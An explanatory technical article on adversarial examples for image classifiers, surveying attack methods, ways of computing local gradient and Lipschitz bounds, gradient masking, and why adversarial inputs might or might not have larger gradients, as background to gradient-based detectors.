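# Local gradient bounds as a signature of adversarial examples, and detectors built on them

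## What are adversarial examples, and which gradients are in question?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and searched for very small pixel changes that would make it mislabel them. In one set, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the photographs looked unchanged to a human.

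Researchers have since proposed detectors, which examine a classifier's inputs and reject suspicious ones. One family of detectors relies on the claim that the gradient of a network's output is larger at adversarial inputs than at inputs the network classifies correctly. Papers on these detectors use "gradient" for several different quantities, and the attacks they test against move inputs to quite different parts of the input space.

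### From input to predicted class

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, x. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes x through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations.

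The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest p, and that p is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the network predicts the first class with 93.6% confidence, though the prediction can still be wrong.

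The margin is the logit of a reference class minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 5 − 2 = 3. Work on attacks often uses the true class as the reference, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) does. With that choice, the margin is negative only when the network is wrong. Detectors don't have access to the true class, so they have to use the predicted class, for which the margin is never negative. The decision boundary is where this margin is zero because two classes tie for the highest logit.

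The loss is the number that a network is trained to minimize. For classifiers it is nearly always the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. In the example above, the loss is 0.07 if the label is the first class and 3.07 if it is the second. Computing the loss therefore requires a label. A detector doesn't have the true label, so if it uses the loss it has to substitute another label, such as the predicted class.

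### Budgets and norms

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to a correctly classified input x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and succeeds if the network assigns x + δ to a wrong class. The number ε is the perturbation budget, whose meaning depends on the norm used to measure δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual choices: L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

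A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a shift of up to eight levels, which could take a value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. All 3,072 values may change at once, and if each changes by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. Pintor and colleagues also test a CIFAR-10 model with a stated L2 budget of 0.5, less than a third of that length.

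Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain this with a linear score, a weighted sum of n input values whose weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score increases by εmn. This increase grows with n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

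### How the attacks work and where they stop

Most attacks use the gradient of a loss or of the logits with respect to the input, because it gives the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect. Six such attacks recur in the literature on gradient-based detection.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss L.
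- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step at a small size and clips the result back into the budget each time; BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, runs the same kind of iteration from random starting points within the budget.
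- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls as the attacker's target class gains on its best rival, up to a lead of κ logits.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Boundary attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong and walks at random along the boundary towards the original, using no information except the predicted label.

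*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between making the perturbation small and making the error confident, and divides attacks into those that maximize the error within a fixed budget and those that look for the smallest perturbation that works. Gradient measurements depend more on where an attack ends up than on which objective it started with. Minimum-distance attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where two classes are nearly tied. They include the Boundary attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, and DeepFool, which multiplies its final perturbation by only 1.02 to cross the boundary. High-confidence attacks continue until the network predicts the wrong class confidently. PGD and BIM-B usually do this, as does the Carlini-Wagner attack when κ is large.

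BIM shows why the stopping rule matters. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) groups iterative FGSM, another name for BIM, with the attacks that use their whole budget. That description fits BIM-B. BIM-A uses the same budget and update but stops as soon as the input is misclassified, so its results lie close to the boundary and it belongs with the minimum-distance attacks. In *Gradient Similarity* (2018), Dhaliwal and Shintre ran both versions on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. Successful perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.32 for BIM-A and 4.42 for BIM-B, compared with 1.03 for DeepFool.

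FGSM uses its whole budget in one step without checking the result, so the altered image may end up far beyond the decision boundary, barely beyond it or still on the correct side. With a large budget, the network's errors tend to be made with high confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of ε = 0.25 and found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

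### Which gradient?

A gradient is a list of a quantity's partial derivatives, and its norm measures how steeply that quantity changes. The gradient that a paper reports at an input depends on three choices: which quantity to differentiate, with respect to what, and whether to look at one point or a whole region.

Take the quantity first. Logits, confidence and loss can have very different slopes at the same input, because the softmax flattens out as the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, the confidence p is a function of the margin alone. Its slope is p(1 − p) times the slope of the margin, and the slope of the loss, taken with the predicted class as the label, has size (1 − p) times that of the margin. Suppose that the margin is equally steep at two inputs, one on the decision boundary and one that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence:

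| Quantity | Slope at 50% confidence | Slope at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Loss for the predicted class | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A detector that measures the size of the margin's gradient would get the same value for these two inputs. The values would differ by a factor of 250 if it used the gradient of the confidence, and by a factor of 500 if it used the gradient of the loss.

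Real networks behave much like this. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from clean images to adversarial versions of them and found that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, so its softmax probability followed an S-shaped curve. They also measured the average gradient of an attack objective, and they say this gradient follows the softmax probability. It rose from 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of about half a million, while the logit's slope hardly changed.

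Logits also have a drawback, because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of them by 100 doesn't change any predicted class, but it makes every logit gradient 100 times larger. Something close to this happens under defensive distillation, a training method intended to protect against attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. A threshold on the logit gradient that suits one network can therefore be useless on another.

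The most familiar gradient is the input gradient, which is taken with respect to the input. It has one entry per input value and describes how the output responds to changes in the image, which most attacks exploit. The layer gradient describes how the output for the predicted class responds to changes in one layer's activations. *AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) builds its detector on this gradient and calls it the "local gradient". The paper refers to the predicted class's "confidence" but defines it before the softmax, so it is a logit. The weight gradient, which Dhaliwal and Shintre use, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It measures how much the loss on this input would change if further training changed the weights slightly.

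By the chain rule, the input gradient is the layer gradient multiplied by the derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the input. If the earlier layers respond only weakly to small changes in the image, the input gradient can be small even when the layer gradient is large, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

Most detectors compute a gradient at the input itself, which takes one backward pass through the network. A local gradient bound instead covers every point within a stated distance of the input. It is either the largest gradient norm in that region or a proven upper bound on it, and is much harder to compute than a single gradient. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region. For a single output on a ball, it equals the largest gradient norm there.

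If the attacker's budget is in L2, the gradient is also measured in L2, but for an L∞ budget it is measured in L1, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If this norm is at most K everywhere within ε of the input, no perturbation of size ε can change the output by more than Kε. The gradient at a single point gives no such limit, because the function may steepen a short distance away. However, dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient at that point estimates the distance to the decision boundary, and the estimate is exact if the network is linear. DeepFool and the attack by Pintor and colleagues both use this estimate to choose their steps.

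The literature also uses the word "bound" more loosely. When Chen and colleagues report that adversarial examples have a larger "bound" of the local gradient, they mean the range of values they measured at individual inputs, without considering a neighbourhood around each input.

### What a detector has to tell apart

A deployed classifier receives clean inputs, which nobody has altered and which it classifies correctly, and it may receive adversarial ones. Every classifier also gets some unaltered inputs wrong, and these misclassified natural inputs are not rare. The CIFAR-10 network in Carlini and Wagner (2017), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, is 91.5% accurate, so it misclassifies about 85 of every 1,000 natural test images.

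Papers also differ on whether failed attacks count as adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack algorithm an adversarial image, though they note that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. *MEAD* (2022), a framework for evaluating detectors, discards altered images that do not fool the classifier. MEAD's stricter convention fits the definition of an adversarial example and keeps failed attacks out of the detection rate.

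In the usual setup, called detect-and-reject, the detector computes a score for each input, such as a gradient norm, and the system refuses to classify any input whose score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Neither rate includes misclassified natural inputs, so the share of those that the detector flags has to be reported separately.

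Judging a detector requires both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner tested a type of detector trained on examples of attacks, and found that on CIFAR-10 it could catch 70% of attacks only by flagging 40% of natural images. If 10 inputs in 1,000 were attacks, a detector with those rates would catch 7 attacks and wrongly flag 396 legitimate inputs.

Many papers instead report the AUC, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless at low false positive rates. If 5% of clean inputs score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack, the AUC is 95%, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives will catch no attacks.

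## How is a local gradient bound computed?

A local gradient bound is hard to compute because it involves a maximum over infinitely many points. If g is the margin, the bound at x for radius r is at least

K(x, r) = max ‖∇g(x′)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Researchers approximate K by computing the gradient at x alone, sampling neighbours of x, comparing the outputs at two points, or proving an upper limit. These methods can give different values even on a network with three hidden neurons.

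### A network small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that a network has two inputs and two classes, A and B, and that the logit of A minus the logit of B is

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) − 3·ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1).

At the input (0, 0) only the first neuron is active, g is 3, and the network predicts A. Let the neighbourhood be the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1, which is an L∞ ball of radius 1, so the L1 norm is the right one for the gradient. Each neuron is either on or off at a given point, and g is linear wherever the same neurons are on. The square has three such regions:

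| Region | Share of the square | Gradient | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left corner, x₁ + x₂ < −1.5 | 3.1% | (4, 4) | 8 |
| Lower right corner, x₁ − x₂ > 1 | 12.5% | (3, −1) | 4 |
| Everywhere else | 84.4% | (1, 1) | 2 |

The true value of K is therefore 8. The steep corner also contains adversarial examples, such as (−1, −1), where g is −0.5 and the network predicts B.

### One backward pass

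The gradient norm at (0, 0) is 2, a quarter of the true maximum. A single gradient can only underestimate the maximum, since the maximum over a region is at least as large as the value at any point in it. The underestimate here makes the estimated distance to the decision boundary too large. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives 3/2 = 1.5, but the boundary is only 0.94 away.

The backward pass can give a wrong gradient only at points where a ReLU's input is exactly zero. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. They prove that for almost every choice of weights, the backward pass gives a valid answer even at such points.

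How far the gradient norm at one point falls below the maximum depends on the network. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) studies wide networks with random weights and no bias terms. In these networks, the gradient norm at one fixed point is usually within a logarithmic factor of the largest gradient norm anywhere, for both L2 and L∞ perturbations. The theorems cover untrained networks, so they don't establish how large the gap is in a trained classifier.

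### Sampling neighbours

One improvement is to compute gradients at many random points near x and keep the largest. If five random points in the square include one in the lower right corner but none in the steep lower left corner, the estimate is 4. Five points miss the steep corner 85% of the time, and a hundred miss it 4% of the time.

Sampling is much less reliable when a network has thousands of inputs. If the network is steep only where 20 particular pixel values all lie in the lower half of their allowed range, a uniform random sample lands there about once in a million tries.

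CLEVER, a method from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tries to correct for the missing maximum with statistics. It draws 1,024 random points around the input, records the largest gradient norm among them, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima:

F(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and F(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

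The reverse Weibull distribution has a finite upper end, a, which serves as the estimate of K. By a theorem in extreme value theory, if the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms in a network of this kind are bounded. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by a, capped at the sampling radius, and estimates a distance within which no attack can succeed.

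The fit passed a standard statistical test for at least 93% of images on every network tested. This is evidence that the fit describes the sampled maxima, but it can't rule out a steep region that no sample reached. In the small network above, if every batch had points in the lower right corner but none in the lower left, all the maxima would be 4 and the fit would have no variation to extrapolate from.

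An attack that succeeds at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score shows that the estimate of K was too low. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack did this for 15% to 25% of images on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks. Computing the score is also slow. One batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds on a 2017 graphics card, so 500 batches take between 24 and 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches are usually enough, but that still takes minutes per image.

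### Comparing two points

Computing the ratio |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖ takes two forward passes and no gradient. Between (0, 0) and (−1, −1) the output falls from 3 to −0.5 over an L∞ distance of 1, so the ratio is 3.5. This is the average of a slope that is 2 for the first three quarters of the way and 8 for the last quarter. An average can't exceed the maximum, so this method also underestimates K.

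The ratio depends heavily on the direction of the step. Between (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) the output doesn't change and the ratio is 0, because the step is at right angles to the gradient. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the gradient. With 3,072 inputs, a short step in a random direction typically gives a ratio of about 1/55 of the gradient's L2 norm.

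An older method by Wood and Zhang (1996) applies extreme value statistics to slopes between random pairs of points. Weng and colleagues used it on a CIFAR-10 network and estimated an average safe L∞ distance of 0.148 for randomly chosen target classes, but an iterative attack succeeded with average changes of 0.023.

The ratio works better with a well-chosen direction. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, move an image by 0.001 in the direction of the gradient and divide the change in the loss by 0.001. This accurately estimates the gradient norm at the image and avoids a second round of backpropagation during training, but it cannot detect steeper regions further away.

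### Proving an upper bound

The remaining approach works from the weights. The gradient of a ReLU network with two hidden layers is a product of matrices,

∇g = W₃ Σ₂ W₂ Σ₁ W₁,

where the W's are the weights and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Only the Σ's vary with the input. A program first computes the range of each neuron's input over the whole neighbourhood. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron's state is fixed. Otherwise the program allows any slope from 0 to 1, and it carries these ranges through the product to get limits on every entry of the gradient.

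In the small network, the first neuron is always on and the other two are uncertain. With s₂ and s₃ for their slopes, the gradient is

(1 + 3s₂ + 2s₃, 1 + 3s₂ − 2s₃).

The first entry is at most 6. The second lies between −1 and 4, so its size is at most 4, and the proved bound is 6 + 4 = 10. This exceeds the true value of 8 because each entry's limit is computed separately. The first entry reaches 6 only if the third neuron is on, and the second reaches 4 only if that neuron is off, so they can't both reach their limits at once.

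The simplest proved bound is the product of the weight matrices' norms, which doesn't depend on the neighbourhood. Here it is 2 × 6 = 12. It is computed as if every neuron were on and every layer stretched its input by the largest possible amount, whether or not the directions that each layer stretches most line up.

So the four methods give 2, 4, 3.5 and 10 for a quantity whose true value is 8.

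In deeper networks the overestimate compounds from layer to layer. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) reduces it with a recursive procedure. If the sign of the partial derivative passing through an uncertain neuron is known, that sign determines the worst-case slope. The program can then fix that slope and merge the weights on either side, which leaves a shallower network to bound. RecurJac's bounds were up to two orders of magnitude lower than those of Fast-Lip, an earlier layer-by-layer method. On a fully connected ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, one bound took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. Two variants that work forwards from the input, and sometimes give tighter bounds, took one hour and five hours.

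Proved bounds are tightest in small neighbourhoods, where few neurons are uncertain. In the example, the bound is 2 up to radius 0.5 and 4 up to radius 0.75, both exact, but it jumps to 10 beyond that. Zhang and colleagues therefore add up the bounds over growing radii. For the small network, this proves that the prediction can't change within a distance of 0.85, whereas dividing the margin by 10 would prove it only within 0.3.

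### How large are the errors in practice?

Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors by computing exact values for small networks. One network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For this network, they computed the values over neighbourhoods of L∞ radius 0.1. The other was trained on an artificial data set with ten inputs.

| Method | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, artificial data |
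|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| Exact (LipMIP) | 0 | 69 s | 0 |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| Product of weight norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

CLEVER erred in both directions, so its result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

For large networks the gap is far wider. Finlay and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant of their CIFAR networks from the largest gradient norm over test images and got at most 14. The product of weight norms gave values between 10¹² and 10²³. The true constant lies somewhere between the two estimates. Finlay and colleagues describe the sampled figure as accurate, partly because it is similar to the smallest slope a function needs to separate the training classes. But that slope is only a minimum, and a network can be much steeper away from the data. They also warn in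 the same paper that the maximum over training data can be a gross underestimate.

### Gradient masking

Sampling can also fail because of how the network is built. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, considers a network that first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. Rounding hardly affects the network's predictions, so it stays as vulnerable as before. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which random samples will almost never hit if it is narrow enough. Numerical rounding can accidentally have the same effect, and CLEVER does not detect it.

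Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any layer that masks the gradient. The designers can keep the rounding when they compute the output and treat it as the identity when they compute the gradient. In a test of this method on a 121-layer ImageNet network with random target classes, the average score was 0.36 without rounding, 0.26 with colours reduced to 3 bits, and 0.28 with JPEG compression. So the masking layers no longer inflated the score. Weng, Zhang and colleagues add that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the flattening caused by the softmax.

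The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already granted that a user could remove a known staircase. His complaint about silent failures still stands, because a user can't tell from a high score alone whether the network is robust or its gradients are hidden.

### What exact computation costs

LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, represents each neuron's on or off state as a binary variable and uses a general-purpose solver for the maximization. Its running time grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the exact L2 constant is NP-hard to compute even with one hidden layer, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor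 that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

Recent work rules out some hoped-for exceptions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of the exact problem to all the usual norms and shows that it persists even with few inputs. Under the same assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that the exact L2 problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer whose output weights all equal 1. Such networks are easy to minimize because they are convex, but finding their steepest point is still hard.

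Exact methods can therefore handle only tiny networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) splits the input space into pieces until the network is linear on each, and discards pieces that can't contain the maximum. It took 21 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons, but hadn't finished after 12 hours on one with two layers of 24. It is faster on a smaller region. For a network of that size with a different activation function, the whole input space took about six minutes, but letting each input vary by only 0.1 around zero cut this to 5 seconds. A run stopped early still returns valid lower and upper bounds. Splittgerber expects splitting alone to scale only to the smallest image networks. For larger models, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) points to a method that combines the same kind of splitting with bounds on the Jacobian and comes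 close to exact results.

### Two meanings of "bound"

The "bound" that Chen and colleagues report is a range of measured values and was not computed with any of the methods above. They read it off plots of a few hundred inputs of each kind, so it depends on which inputs they plotted, and other inputs could fall outside it.

The gradient norm at a point can separate a clean input from an adversarial example made from it even when the true local gradient bound can't. The two inputs are close together, and any neighbourhood of the clean input that contains the adversarial example also includes the gradient there. In the small network, the gradient norm is 2 at (0, 0) and 8 at the adversarial point (−1, −1), so a threshold between the two would separate them. But the largest gradient norm within distance 1 is 8 for both points, so a detector that computed the true local gradient bound at that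 radius couldn't tell them apart.

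## Why might an adversarial input have a larger gradient?

The small network above is steeper at the adversarial point (−1, −1) than at the clean input (0, 0) only because its weights happen to put a steep corner there. There are three more general arguments for expecting a difference: the margin has to fall a long way over a short distance, the softmax flattens the output at confidently classified inputs, and attacks that follow the gradient may end up in unusually steep regions. These arguments concern different gradients, and not all of them give a reason to expect a larger gradient at the adversarial input than at the clean input next to it.

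### The margin has to fall over a short distance

Suppose a network assigns a clean input x to class A and a nearby adversarial input x′ to class B. Let g be the logit of A minus the logit of B, and let the margin m at each input be the predicted class's logit minus the runner-up's. At x, g is at least m(x), because B's logit can't be higher than the runner-up's. At x′, the network predicts B, so g is at most −m(x′) for the same reason. Therefore, g falls by at least m(x) + m(x′) along the straight line from x to x′.

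The average slope along the line is this fall divided by the line's length, and the steepest point is at least as steep as the average. Since the slope in any one direction can't exceed the gradient norm, some point on the line has

‖∇g‖ ≥ (m(x) + m(x′)) / ‖x′ − x‖.

If the margins are 6 and 2 and the two inputs are 0.5 apart, the gradient norm is at least (6 + 2)/0.5 = 16 somewhere on the line between them.

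*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved a one-sided form of this inequality. If no logit difference has a gradient norm above K within distance R of x, then no perturbation shorter than both m(x)/K and R can change the predicted class. So if an input with margin 6 has an adversarial example at distance 0.5, some logit difference must have a gradient norm of at least 12 somewhere within that distance. The derivation above adds the term m(x′), which is not in the theorem and raises the bound from 12 to 16.

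The inequality doesn't fix where on the line the steep point is. The table gives four invented cases in which g falls from 6 to −2 over a distance of 0.5:

| Where g falls fastest | Slope at x | Slope at x′ | Steepest slope on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally fast everywhere | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| In the last fifth of the line | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| In the first fifth | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| In the middle fifth | 4 | 4 | 64 |

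All four satisfy the inequality, but the adversarial input is steeper than the clean one in only one of them.

As in the small network, a local gradient bound that covers the whole line doesn't help distinguish x from x′, because at radius 0.5 it is at least 16 for both. At radius 0.1 the bounds would differ in the second and third cases, but x would have the larger bound in one case and x′ in the other.

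The inequality distinguishes inputs that have an adversarial example nearby from inputs that don't. In an undefended network, almost every clean image has one. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 96.2% on unaltered images to 2.6% under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. If a clean image has a margin of 6 and such an attack succeeds, the L1 norm of the gradient must reach at least 191 somewhere within the budget. Nearly all clean images are therefore close to a steep point, whether or not anyone attacks them.

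Trained networks seem closest to the first row of the table. Roth and colleagues found that the logit difference between the original class and the target class changes at a nearly constant rate along the direction of a successful attack. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's observation that the target logit rises almost linearly. A constant slope along the line doesn't imply a constant gradient norm, since the gradient may have components perpendicular to the line, but it gives no sign of a steep region around x′.

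The two gradients are exactly equal if x and x′ lie in the same linear piece of a ReLU network, a case that the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers. The adversarial example can then be close to the clean input only if the margin at the clean input is small or the shared gradient is steep.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) also describes large gradients at the clean images. In this model, training images lie on a low-dimensional surface, and the decision boundary runs very close to that surface, with shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. Large derivatives perpendicular to the surface allow the dimples to be shallow, which makes them easier to learn but also puts adversarial examples very close to the images. An attack moves an image a tiny distance ε to the boundary and another ε beyond it. If the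 slope is the same on both sides, the network is as confident after the attack as before it.

A network could also be flat around its training images and steep only between classes. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier roughly as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The gradient of such a network would be largest as an attack crossed the transition, and would fall if the attack continued far enough into the wrong class.

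### Softmax saturation

The argument from the softmax does predict a difference between x and x′, and the difference can be very large. It rests on the factor p(1 − p) by which, with two classes, the softmax scales the margin's gradient. Let p be the probability of the original class, and let the logit gap m be the logit of that class minus the logit of the other. The factor is greatest at the decision boundary, where m is 0, and shrinks almost exponentially on both sides. The table follows an attack that starts from a clean input with a gap of 8:

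| Logit gap m | Predicted class and confidence | p(1 − p) | Relative to the clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | original, 99.97% | 0.000335 | 1 |
| 0.5 | original, 62% | 0.235 | 701 |
| 0 | tie, 50% | 0.25 | 746 |
| −0.5 | wrong, 62% | 0.235 | 701 |
| −4 | wrong, 98.2% | 0.0177 | 53 |
| −8 | wrong, 99.97% | 0.000335 | 1 |
| −12 | wrong, 99.999% | 0.0000061 | 0.018 |

If the margin has the same slope everywhere, an adversarial input just past the boundary has a confidence gradient about 700 times as large as the clean input's. At a gap of 8 on the wrong side, the adversarial input's gradient is the same as the clean input's. At a gap of 12, it is about 55 times smaller, so a detector that thresholds the gradient would rate the adversarial input as safer than the clean one.

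Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, make this argument for the cross-entropy loss, with the predicted class as the label. If c is the predicted class, the gradient of this loss is

∇L = Σ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇z_c), summed over all classes j other than c.

The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 minus the confidence, so the gradient norm of the loss is at most (1 − confidence) times the largest gradient norm of any logit difference. This bound, which is not in their paper, holds for any number of classes. A confident prediction therefore has a small loss gradient unless the logits are extremely steep.

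Li and colleagues split the classifier into a part that computes features, a final linear layer and the softmax. They argue that the loss gradient grows as an input gets closer to the decision boundary in feature space. Attacks that minimize the L2 size of the perturbation stop close to the boundary, so the adversarial inputs they produce should have large gradients. The argument is not a proof, because the gradients of the logit differences also vary from input to input. If these were much smaller near the boundary, they could cancel the effect of the softmax, so the paper says only that inputs near the boundary "usually" have larger gradients.

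The paper then contrasts L2 attacks with L∞ attacks, which it says usually land far from the boundary and have gradients similar to those of normal inputs. But the saturation argument doesn't depend on the norm. An L2 attack that uses all of a large budget will also end up deep inside the wrong class, and BIM-A, an L∞ attack, stops near the boundary. The stopping rule is therefore a better guide than the norm to how far from the boundary an attack lands. Roth and colleagues found that PGD examples lay farther from the decision boundary than natural images did (0.37 compared with 0.27). Saturation should make the confidence gradient at such examples about as small as at clean inputs, or smaller.

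There is some evidence that the softmax factor dominates in practice. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, assume that the logits' gradients have about the same size for every class and every input. From this they derive approximate limits on the gradient norm of the true class's probability p:

√(nM/(n − 1)) · p(1 − p) ≤ ‖∇p‖ ≤ √(2M) · p(1 − p).

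Here n is the number of classes and M is the average squared gradient norm of a logit. For ten classes, the upper limit is only 1.34 times the lower one, so the probability alone nearly determines the gradient norm. The limits fitted well when Novak and colleagues measured 1,000 non-adversarial CIFAR-10 test images on a fully connected network. Some misclassified images had gradients many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, although the very largest gradients also came mostly from misclassified images. The formula predicts this if some of the mistakes are confident.

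*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the vanishingly small gradients it reports. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output has already converged to its final value.

Saturation doesn't affect the gradient of the margin or of a single logit. Chen and colleagues define their layer gradient as the gradient of a logit. They report absolute values up to a thousand times as large for adversarial examples, about the ratio that saturation produces at gaps of 8 or 9. But if their code follows their definition, saturation can't be the reason.

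Chen and colleagues show mathematically that a perturbation changes the first layer's output and that later layers can magnify the change until the predicted class is different. This explains the misclassification but gives no further reason to expect a larger gradient, because a large change in the output doesn't imply a large derivative at the adversarial input. They leave the question of the gradient to experiment.

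### Do attacks move towards steep regions?

Finlay and colleagues base their detector on a different hypothesis, that attacks which follow the gradient tend to move images to regions where the loss gradient is large, unless something penalizes the attacks for doing so. If this is right, the gradient is large at adversarial inputs because of the path the attack took, and moving further past the decision boundary would not necessarily make it small again.

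The same paper contains a Taylor expansion of the loss ℓ around the clean image:

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + terms of order ‖δ‖².

To first order, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖, where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient at the clean image. This explains why some clean images are easier to attack than others, and why a network with smaller gradients should be more robust. But a first-order expansion treats the gradient as constant, so it can't show that the gradient is larger at the adversarial image.

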